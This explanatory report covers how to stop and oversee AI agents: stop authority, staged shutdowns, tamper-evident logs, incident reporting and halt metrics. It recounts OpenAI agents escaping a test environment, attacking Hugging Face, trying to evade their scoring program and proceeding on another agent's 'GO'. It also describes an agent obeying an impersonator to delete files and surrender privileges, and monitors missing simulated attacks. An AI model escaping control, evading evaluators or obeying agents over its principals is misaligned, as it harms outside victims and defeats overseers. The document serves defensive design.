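Suppose suppliers agree to cancel 28 of the 40 orders and reduce nine to a normal quantity, but have already shipped the other three. A buyer has to decide whether to return those goods or pay for them. The finance department can make any payment through its own account, so nobody needs to reactivate the agent's key. The 12 orders in the queue never went out, but staff should copy them before deleting anything because they may help explain the fault.

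Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook. The agent may have set a timer to reorder at midnight, handed part of its work to another agent, or arranged weekly deliveries that a supplier's own system will continue. The blocked credentials should stop the midnight order, but only the supplier can cancel the weekly deliveries.

Finally, someone has to check each stop site. The provider confirms that it has received no requests from the agent since the halt. The bank and suppliers confirm that they reject its credentials, and the cloud company checks its records to confirm that no other copy of the program is running. Engineers also make sure that the server will not restart the program automatically. The model's servers, the chips and the power stay on because other customers need them, so the company only has to confirm that the agent is no longer using them. The company should keep watching until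 after midnight in case it missed a timer.

### If someone cuts the server first

Suppose an engineer instead responds at 10:01 by shutting down the controlling program's server. Orders may stop, but the payment key still works. If the company keeps a spare server for reliability, that server may automatically start a second copy of the program and resume buying.

If a supplier takes three seconds to confirm each order, about two orders at any moment will also be in transit, sent but with no recorded reply. When the server comes back, the program may treat them as failed and send them again. Giving every order a unique number lets the supplier reject the duplicates.

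Suddenly shutting down a purchasing program's server can erase order records that the program has not yet saved. If the script for cancelling orders runs on the same server, it stops too. Buyers then have to reconstruct the list of orders from suppliers' emails while the suppliers continue to pack the goods.

An engineer sometimes has to act on the server first, for example if an intruder has taken it over or the agent is attacking other systems. Disconnecting the server from the network is then usually better than turning it off, because this stops outside communication while preserving the contents of its memory. Someone still has to revoke the credentials, because an intruder may have copied them.

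### When other people depend on the system

Halting a system at the provider can affect people with no connection to the incident. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals at allied institutions, as Lawfare notes. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warned that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and urged organisations to prepare for one.

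Withdrawing a system becomes more disruptive the longer people use it. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other systems depended on either. They warn that a shutdown in some industries could now cause deaths, and they fear that companies will become less willing to order shutdowns.

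A staged shutdown can reduce this harm. Suppose a provider has to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use, including a hospital that relies on it to sort patients' messages by urgency. The provider could cut off ordinary customers first and keep the hospital on an approved list, with fewer features and closer monitoring. It would disconnect the hospital once staff had confirmed that their fallback was working.

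The stages need deadlines, or one unprepared customer could keep a dangerous model running indefinitely. An attacker who gains control of an approved account could also keep using the model until that account is disconnected. If the model could cause a catastrophe within minutes, the provider may have to disconnect everyone at once and help the hospital afterwards. Staging is more suitable when the approved uses are unlikely to contribute to the harm.

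*Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers and safety-critical customers agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into their contracts. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The provider should contact these customers first when it plans a halt. Contracts that promise a minimum level of service also need an exception for emergencies, so that a provider isn't under pressure to restart a dangerous model.

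A fallback has to handle the volume of work it takes over. If the hospital receives 600 messages an hour and a nurse can sort 30, it needs 20 nurses. This is easy to miss if the plan only calls for staff to sort messages by hand, but a practice run would reveal the shortage. The hospital should also check that its backup software doesn't use the same model through another vendor, since both would then fail together.

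Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. The minimum would differ by industry, but should be enough to assess patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. American continuity rules already cover emergency operations and recovery, but none that Perez cites requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Such a duty would cost money, because a hospital, for example, would have to keep enough people trained in work they rarely do. The expense seems reasonable for urgent care, but excessive for a system that books routine appointments.

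Some harm is avoidable if actions do not become final immediately. Perez proposes delaying the effect of certain actions, such as by holding a bank transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. The purchasing agent could hold each order for ten minutes before sending it. If it began over-ordering at 10:00 and a buyer noticed at 10:05, all 200 orders would still be waiting, and the company could delete them without calling any suppliers. Urgent orders would need an exception, which should require a buyer's approval so that a faulty agent cannot bypass the delay by marking everything urgent.

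## Deciding who may order a stop

Delaying each order by ten minutes helps only if the person who notices a problem has permission to act on it. The company must therefore decide in advance who may stop the agent and how much of it each person may stop.

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Sees visible harm at once | Mistakes and pranks |
| Trained operator | Knows how to halt the system safely | May be absent, or explain the problem away |
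| Deployer's manager | Knows which work the company can do without | Answers for the cost of halting |
| Provider | Sees the same fault across many customers | Cannot tell whether 4,000 filters is a sensible order |
| Automatic mechanism | Acts within seconds at any hour | Catches only what somebody foresaw |
| Public authority | Can overrule a company that wants to carry on | Usually needs days, and lacks the company's data |

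The cost of a false stop largely determines how many people should be able to order one. Suppose 50 employees can stop the purchasing agent, and each does so by mistake once every two years. That makes 25 false stops a year. If each is a short pause that costs $300, the company loses $7,500. If each is a full halt that costs $50,000, it loses $1.25 million. It makes sense to let all 50 pause the agent but only a few order a full halt.

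Expertise matters less when the hazard is obvious. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is in the room. The child can see the danger but has no account with permission to stop the agent. A warehouse clerk surrounded by unwanted filters has much the same problem if stopping the agent requires a purchasing login.

Deployers often notice harm before providers do, but they cannot inspect the model. Perez contrasts them with airlines, which don't build their aircraft either. Airlines can challenge a manufacturer because they employ engineers and monitor flight data. A deployer should therefore be able to stop its own agent without the provider's agreement. The provider needs separate authority to halt a model when a fault in it affects many customers.

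Public authorities can act on incomplete evidence, but even a fast decision takes days. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the American one on 13 March, all before investigators had established the cause. The purchasing agent would place 172,800 orders in those three days.

### The refinery rule

California changed its rules for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. As Perez describes the rule, any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Federal law already made qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdowns. Other workers could refuse a task they reasonably believed would kill or seriously injure them, but refusing did not shut down the unit.

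This division suits a refinery because the worker beside a leaking pipe may notice the danger first, while the operator knows the order in which to shut things down. Anyone copying the rule's wording should check the current text. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* would amend parts of it, including several definitions.

The rule's weakness is that the operator can disregard a recommendation. A company that uses a purchasing agent can avoid this by letting an employee's report pause the agent immediately, because a short pause is safe. The duty manager can then decide whether to go further.

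British trains use a similar compromise. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform, the brakes come on. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that passengers can get off safely.

A person who pulls an alarm may not know that it has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them so. An employee who reports the purchasing agent should get an immediate reply confirming the pause. Otherwise the employee may try something worse, such as unplugging the server.

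### Why available stops go unused

In 340 of the incidents that Perez studied, a stop was available but nobody used it. The escalator death at Davis station in February 2026 is a simple example. The stop button was marked, and anyone may press it in an emergency, as the transit authority stressed in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

Some riders may have assumed that only staff should use the button. Indifference does not fully explain what happened. Two riders briefly pulled at Steven McCluskey before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Perez also cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases.

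A clear duty to act probably helps. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that the station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider fell at Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington. But at Davis station in July, another rider pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Two accidents cannot show how much difference the manager's duty made.

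Even trained professionals with a duty to stop often carry on. Pilots are supposed to climb away and try again when a landing approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too high or too fast shortly before touchdown. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Most of the other 97% of unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, which makes the next one seem acceptable. A go-around also takes time and burns fuel, and the pilot may have to justify it. A buyer who has dismissed fifty false alarms about the purchasing agent has similarly learned to dismiss the next one. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

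Automation bias makes a missed stop more likely, but people can also override a machine that is right, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. Telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore replace some missed stops with false ones.

Oversight policies such as the 41 that Ben Green reviewed ignore these limits, and the overseer may take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang called such an overseer a "liability sponge". The purchasing agent's duty manager would be one if the company held the manager responsible for bad orders without providing a way to see the queue or revoke the payment key. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary.

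### The case for keeping a human decision

These failures don't by themselves justify automating every stop, because automatic interventions can also be dangerous. In the 737 MAX, flight-control software that responded to faulty sensor readings contributed to two fatal crashes. Similarly, an order counter with bad data could halt a purchasing agent that was working properly, just as a factory was about to run out of parts.

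Automatic monitors also miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The test was part of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current monitors may do better.

People can use information that nobody built into the mechanism. For example, a manager may know that a supplier is about to close for a week, or that a hospital is waiting for a particular part. Someone also has to explain the decision to the people it hurts.

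The argument for a human decision is therefore strongest for long or widespread halts, where the harm depends on who needs the system. It is much weaker for a brief pause, which does little harm and has to start quickly. An automatic mechanism should be able to pause the purchasing agent without approval, but a person should normally decide whether to shut it down.

### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

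In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could see the attack but had no control over the agents, and OpenAI, which controlled them, did not know they were responsible.

OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report that it had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another internal team had noticed unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance.

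The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data had been affected.

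On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. The following day, the two companies found that they both had evidence of the same stolen credentials. Attribution took seven days from the end of the intrusion, or nine from its start. Perez gives a figure of four days, apparently counting from Hugging Face's announcement.

Hugging Face's defence protected its own systems but did not stop the agents, which spent the following days attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. Even after OpenAI knew the source, a complete halt took time. The company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

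Agents could carry an identifier showing outsiders whom to call, but an agent that evades its controls might also hide the identifier. OpenAI was better placed to stop the agents early, and on 27 June its staff had an alert and the authority to act.

### Pausing unless someone clears the alarm

OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Staff now pause the activity unless they clear the alarm within 30 minutes of being paged. These alerts go out at any hour, and responders may end the activity immediately.

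Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and clearing the alarm takes more time after that. The full delay could therefore reach an hour, which is far too long for the purchasing agent.

The procedure also depends on staff responding when paged. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if they do not respond within a short period. It also plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

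The procedure would be stronger if it defined a false alarm strictly. Responders should have to show that the activity is permitted and harmless, not just identify its source. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the evaluation behind the suspicious activity, which may have made the activity seem acceptable. Staff at DuPont's La Porte plant also had a familiar explanation for the alarms that preceded the fatal release.

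OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting such behaviour, so the estimate may not apply to a different kind of failure. The new default may matter more than an earlier warning, since the people who received the June alert decided not to act.

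Pausing by default works only if alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the purchasing agent's 57,600 daily orders. That produces 576 false alarms a day, or one every two and a half minutes. At ten minutes each, clearing them would take 96 hours of staff time a day. If each alarm paused the whole agent until someone cleared it, the agent would hardly ever run.

A second check that wrongly confirmed 5% of those alarms would still leave about 29 false alarms a day. For these alarms, the company should hold only the order concerned. It can reserve pausing the whole agent for rarer signs, such as an order that exceeds a ceiling.

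### Checking who gave the order

Making a stop easier to order also makes it easier to abuse. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

Agents can make impersonation much more damaging. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), cited by Perez, describes a stranger who changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

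A false order to continue can be just as harmful, because an agent's decision to pause gives little protection if any message can reverse it. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because it recognised that an action was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on.

Perez therefore argues that systems independent of the agent should verify and carry out a stop order. A separate service, rather than the purchasing agent, should check the duty manager's security key to establish that the message is really from the manager, confirm that the manager has authority for that action, and revoke the agent's credentials.

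How strictly a system verifies who sent an order should depend on what a forged order could do. A forged pause costs a few hundred dollars, so a button in the warehouse needs no password. A forged shutdown costs far more, and a forged restart could put a dangerous agent back to work. Nobody should be able to use the stop mechanism to delete records or transfer the agent's privileges.

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make a stop order harder to forge but would also delay genuine stops. If two managers each independently have an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, at least one will answer in that time 96% of the time, but both will only 64% of the time. Either manager should therefore be able to stop the agent, while a restart can wait for two approvals.

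### Authority over the purchasing agent

The following invented arrangement applies at all hours. At night, an on-call manager takes over the duty manager's powers.

| Situation | Who may act | Immediate effect | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders pass a ceiling, or monitoring goes silent | Automatic mechanism | Blocks new orders and revokes the agent's credentials | The agent stays stopped |
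| Two checks both flag an order | Automatic mechanism | Holds that order | The order stays on hold |
| An employee sees something wrong | Any employee, by warehouse button or internal phone | Suspends all ordering | A separate service revokes the credentials after 30 minutes |
| A supplier questions an order | The supplier, through a dedicated phone line | Holds orders to that supplier | The hold continues; complaints from three unrelated suppliers in a day suspend all ordering |
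| A caller claims to represent a court, regulator or bank | Duty manager | Suspends ordering while the manager calls back on a listed number | The suspension continues |
| Someone suspects fraud or an intruder | Any employee may suspend; the duty manager or deputy may shut down | Suspends all ordering | A separate service revokes the credentials after five minutes |
| Someone asks to restart the agent | Heads of purchasing and finance, together | None until both approve | The agent stays stopped |

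When a suspension begins at night, the alert goes first to the on-call manager, then to the deputy after ten minutes, and to the head of purchasing after another ten. If each has an 80% chance of answering in time, a single contact would miss an average of ten out of 50 night alerts a year. With three contacts, an alert would go unanswered on average about once every two and a half years. But a telephone failure could affect all three at once, so the automatic response has to work without them.

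An unanswered alert also means no buyer has taken over the essential purchases. The company can reduce the risk of running out by stocking enough of each of the 60 essential items to last the longest time a buyer might be unavailable. If that is a three-day holiday weekend, a 12-hour reserve is too small.

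## Keeping the records a stop depends on

A manager who answers an alert at night learns what the agent has been doing mainly from its log, the software's running record of its own activity. The company needs this log for three purposes.

| Purpose | What the log must contain | How soon someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the trigger | The time, item, quantity, supplier and result of each order, and every alarm | Within seconds |
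| Prove that the halt worked | What happened at each stop site and when, plus regular signs that the log itself still works | Within minutes |
| Assign the cost | Software versions, instructions, the data the agent used, credentials, approvals and shared order numbers | Months or years later |

Proving that an agent stopped is difficult because it means showing that the agent did nothing afterward. If the log contains no orders after 10:01, either the agent or the recorder may have stopped. The recorder should therefore write an entry every few seconds, even when the agent is idle. Staff should record the command that revoked the key and also the failed test order, as evidence that the key no longer works.

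Deciding who bears the cost requires the most detailed records. A supplier seeking compensation will want to know which stock figure the agent read and whether anyone dismissed an earlier alarm. The parties' clocks also have to agree. If the bank's clock runs a minute fast, a halt that took one minute and 50 seconds will appear to have taken two minutes and 50 seconds.

### A sample record

This invented record covers the last order before the purchasing agent reached its ceiling at 10:01.

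| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Incident 14, order 88213 |
| Time | 10:00:58 |
| Agent and model version | Agent 3.2, model M-5 of 4 September |
| Instruction | Restock any item with less than a week's supply; stock reading for air filters: 12 |
| Tool call | Order 4,000 air filters from supplier 17 |
| Credential | Supplier login 17-B |
| Result | Supplier accepted the order |
| Alarm | 10:01:00, filter orders passed three times normal weekly use |
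| Person or rule that intervened | 10:01:00, ceiling rule blocked new orders; 10:01:20, separate service revoked the payment key and logins |
| Confirmation from each site | 10:01:50, supplier and bank refused a test order and payment; 10:40, provider reported no further requests; 10:50, cloud company found no other copy running |

The log includes the login but never the password, because anyone who could read a logged password could use it to place orders. The last three rows come from separate entries that share an incident number, because filling them in on the original entry would mean editing the log.

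Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller record that lists the action the model requested separately from the action the software carried out. If the model requested 400 filters but the supplier received an order for 4,000, the fault lies in the controlling program. The record also covers any human approval, including what the approver saw on screen.

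Separate fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched logs of simulated agent work for events involving an automatic safety check. A search by field returned only relevant events, while a plain text search returned about 76 irrelevant results for each relevant one.

Experts disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may expose private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. The right choice probably depends on what the record is for. OpenAI monitors its agents' reasoning to catch danger early, but a dispute with a supplier is mostly about what the agent ordered. The company could keep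 the reasoning for a few weeks and exclude it from the permanent record.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, so the requirement probably covers the company's applicant-ranking system but not its purchasing agent. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its daily operation.

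Article 12 lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no similar list for the ranking system and does not expressly require a record of a halt.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The company must therefore find out which logs it controls. If the provider hosts the ranking system, the company may hold very few logs, so its contract should give it access to the rest.

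Six months is short for a harm that builds up slowly. The public inquiry into Australia's robodebt scheme, for example, reported eight years after the scheme began. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which could be longer, but leaves the choice to the operator.

The National Law Review reported that the amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

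### Formats for agent logs

The standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to fill in much of the missing detail. National standards bodies voted on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June the ISO/IEC draft had reached its final-draft stage and the related European draft, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry, so neither was final.

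*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would all trigger log entries. The entries would cover errors in detail, including failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery. A system that orders too much produces no error, so a deployer would also need to log order quantities and limits.

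The draft also sets no fixed log format, although an annex offers a sample. This flexibility makes the draft easier to adopt, but two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that nobody can match automatically.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already gives engineers a common format for reporting software activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the error type and the number of tokens. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so engineers could see whether a provider had substituted a different one.

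Instructions and messages are optional in this format, so a company that records only the standard fields may know that its agent called a model at 10:00:57 but not what the agent asked for. Greptime (2026), a database company, also found that the format's AI conventions were still officially in development in May and that every recent release had changed them. One release renamed the field that identifies the provider, so an investigator comparing logs from before and after that change would have to search for both names. Each log should therefore include its format version.

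### What cars record

Vehicle law is more precise about what to store, how long to keep it and who may read it.

| Rule | What the vehicle stores | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar data from the five seconds before a crash (20 seconds for future models, under a 2024 amendment) | Until a later crash overwrites it, though some serious crashes lock the record | The owner or lessee; others generally need consent or a court order |
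| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, made an emergency manoeuvre or failed | 2,500 events, or about six months of use | National law decides |
| Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act | Time and position when control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs | Six months, or three years after an accident | Traffic authorities on request, and people who need it for an accident claim |

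The European rules deal mostly with whether the person or the machine was driving. Determining this takes very little data, which the UN regulation requires to remain readable even if the car loses its main power supply. A purchasing agent needs a similar record of every transfer of control to prevent later disputes over whether the agent or a buyer placed an order.

The German retention rule is also worth copying, because it sets a short retention period for routine data and extends it after an accident. But unlike a crash, bad orders may go unnoticed until the company counts its stock months later. The company should therefore keep the purchasing agent's ordinary order records at least until the next full stock count.

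*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that vehicle software already faces traceability requirements, while agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent. It predicts that the first rule requiring audit trails across several industries will probably follow an accident. That seems too pessimistic about Europe, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems in many industries. Most agents, however, fall outside that category.

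### Protecting the log from the agent

The agent must not be able to alter its own log. It could delete entries by mistake while clearing disk space, or a fraudster could use a hidden instruction to get it to erase an order. A capable agent might also alter the log for its own ends. Perez recounts that OpenAI's escaped agents tried to evade the automated program scoring them, and an agent that does that might also tamper with a log.

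A separate program should write the log to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. An administrator or an intruder might still replace the whole log, but chained hashes make this detectable.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and any change produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

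| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:58, agent orders 4,000 filters | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:01:00, rule blocks new orders | 7c1e | b20d |
| 3 | 10:01:20, service revokes the payment key | b20d | 49fa |

If someone changes 4,000 to 400 in the first entry, its fingerprint might become e583. The second entry still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch. The forger could hide this by recalculating the second and third entries too, but the chain would then no longer end in 49fa. If the company had already sent 49fa to its bank or auditor, the bank or auditor could show that the log had changed. They could also detect the deletion of the third entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the remaining two entries would still match.

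Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and publish a fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added 512 bytes and 48 millionths of a second per event. Publishing in batches of 100 cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At one event per order, the purchasing agent would add about 11 gigabytes a year and cost $1.32 a day in publishing fees.

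The researchers consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If both sides have agreed on an outside auditor, a service simpler than a blockchain may also be cheaper. A blockchain is more useful between companies that haven't agreed on whom to trust. The purchasing agent's company already has a bank and regular suppliers, so sending one of them a fingerprint of its records every few minutes would probably be enough.

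A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. An intruder who controls the recorder can add false entries from then on, and can rewrite recent ones that no outsider has a fingerprint for. With batches of 100 orders, the intruder can rewrite up to two and a half minutes of activity. The chain also cannot reveal an order that never reached the recorder. The company can catch such an order only by comparing its log with other parties' records, such as the bank's list of payments.

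### Tracing one act across several firms

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for faster delivery, and the supplier's agent books a $9,000 courier through a third company's agent. Each company sees only its own part of the exchange. *The Singapore Consensus* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the records of such exchanges coherent. But when agents from separate firms deal with each other directly, there may be no single company operating that layer.

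*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every request between agents carry an identifier for the overall task and another for the request that led to it. The log should also record both agents, the permissions involved and the outcome. An investigator could then work back from the courier to the original instruction, provided every company passes the identifiers on. If the identifiers have a 90% chance of surviving each of three handovers, the whole trail survives only 73% of the time.

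The identifiers show who made a request, but not whether anyone authorised it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend a signed token that states what the requesting company permits. If the purchasing agent's token allowed $500 for delivery, the supplier would struggle to claim that the company had approved the $9,000 courier.

Outsiders also need to know who is responsible for an agent they have never dealt with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. People dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down.

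In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues included identifiers in a larger set of shared systems outside the agents, along with ways to report incidents and reverse harmful actions. They also proposed giving agents their own channels to online services, which a provider could close without disconnecting human users.

An escaped agent may hide its identifier, so services would also have to treat unidentified agents differently. For example, a supplier's website could refuse automated orders above $1,000 that lack a valid identifier. Permanent identifiers would let websites track the people who use agents, so an ordinary user's agent should have a new identifier each session, traceable to a name only under defined conditions.

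### Privacy, trade secrets and lost logs

A detailed log of an agent's behaviour also shows which buyers approve orders quickly, what each supplier charges and perhaps who has applied for a job. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use a log kept for safety to judge their performance.

The company can reduce this risk by encrypting the contents of each entry, storing them separately, and keeping only their fingerprints in the chain. Under the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so in a dispute over three orders, the company could open those three entries without revealing its other suppliers' prices. But a court could demand the key to a whole batch, which would open everything in it.

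This arrangement also makes it easier to delete personal data. If a job applicant has a right to erasure, the company can destroy the encrypted contents without breaking the chain. The remaining fingerprint isn't completely anonymous, because someone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. Adding a random number to the contents before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company deletes that number too.

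Some stop conditions also require sensitive information. For example, a trigger based on selection rates requires data on each applicant's sex or ethnic group. A separate service could hold this data and record only the totals, so the log would not have to contain it for each person.

Providers may refuse to disclose logs, claiming that they contain trade secrets. That is sometimes true, but Perez argues that labelling material sensitive should not be enough to avoid scrutiny. A regulator or an independent expert could examine the logs in confidence.

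Perez notes that a power cut can destroy or corrupt logs. The purchasing agent's recorder should therefore copy each order to a second machine before the controlling program sends it, then add the supplier's reply. After a power cut, staff need to check any order without a recorded reply. If the second machine fails, orders have to wait, which makes the agent slightly less reliable. Copying the log only once a minute would avoid the wait but could lose the records of 40 orders.

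### Where incident reports go

A company's own log cannot show whether other companies have had the same problem. If a fault affects one agent in 200 each year, a company with one agent may never see it. A shared register covering 2,000 agents would receive about ten reports a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

Several governments now require reports, but they keep them largely out of public view.

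| Law | Deadline for a serious or critical incident | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Two to 15 days, depending on the incident | No public register of incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | An annual anonymised summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | An annual report |

Perez, who compares these rules, also found that neither American law specifies what the agency must do with a report or ensures that it has the expertise to assess one. The agency could therefore receive a timely report of an AI agent deceiving its developer and not act on it. Vietnam collects incident reports through a single national portal, which publishes sanctions but not the reports.

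European law is stronger on this point. Article 73(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the reporting duty as starting on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems. During those sixteen months, a provider might have to explain an incident that the Act did not require it to record.

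Reports also depend on a company's willingness to make them. California and Connecticut protect certain employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which helps when a company does not report them itself. Deployers can also report, but under Article 26 they must tell the provider about a serious incident before they tell the authorities. Perez would have them tell both at once, and would require the authority to evaluate credible evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

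Publishing every report in full would expose security flaws and discourage companies from being candid. A short public entry giving the type of system, the harm, the halt time and the cause would avoid most of both problems. If an entry described an agent that misread a supplier's new catalogue, the company running the purchasing agent could check its own orders the same day.

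## Testing and measuring the stop

A public register of halt times is useful only if every company measures them the same way. The six measures below cover most of what a supplier, insurer or customer would want to compare. The results are invented and describe one bad year for the purchasing agent.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt time | From the first harmful act until a test confirms the halt, split into detection, decision and effect | 7 minutes in the worst incident: 1.5, 5 and 0.5 |
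| Confirmed sites | Share of stop sites with evidence that the halt took effect | 5 of 6 |
| Acts left to reverse | Harmful acts still unresolved at the halt and one day later | 280, then 12 |
| False stops | Halts that a later review finds unnecessary | 4 |
| Missed stops | Share of needed halts that did not happen | 1 of 5 |
| Fallback availability | Share of halts and drills in which the fallback took over in time and kept up with essential work | 11 of 12 |

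False stops and missed stops should be reported together, because a company can easily reduce one by increasing the other. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested web page text meant to halt misbehaving agents. They also tested it on legitimate agents, since a switch that halted everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Every text also disturbed legitimate agents. Process engineers track both errors too. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand list the rate of spurious trips alongside the probability that a safety function fails when needed.

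Missed stops are the hardest to count because often nobody noticed the fault. The company can check a random sample of past orders, or plant known faults and count how many trigger a halt. It can't rely on published detection rates for AI monitors, which range from about half of simulated attacks in the Anthropic test that Axios reported to about 95% of violations in other experiments.

### How many orders get through

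The number of harmful acts before a halt is their rate multiplied by the halt time:

harmful acts = rate × (detection + decision + effect)

In the worst incident, every order was bad. The order counter took 1.5 minutes to raise an alarm, the duty manager took 5 minutes to answer and decide, and revoking the payment key took 0.5 minutes. At 40 orders a minute, 40 × (1.5 + 5 + 0.5) = 280 bad orders went out.

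The costs in this table are also invented, but the comparison is one that any company can make.

| Part | Orders let through | Possible improvement | Orders avoided | Cost | Cost per order avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | Count orders every five seconds | 57 | $6,000 | $105 |
| Decision | 200 | Pause automatically, then call the manager | 200 | $2,000 | $10 |
| Effect | 20 | Make revocation almost instant | 20 | $15,000 | $750 |

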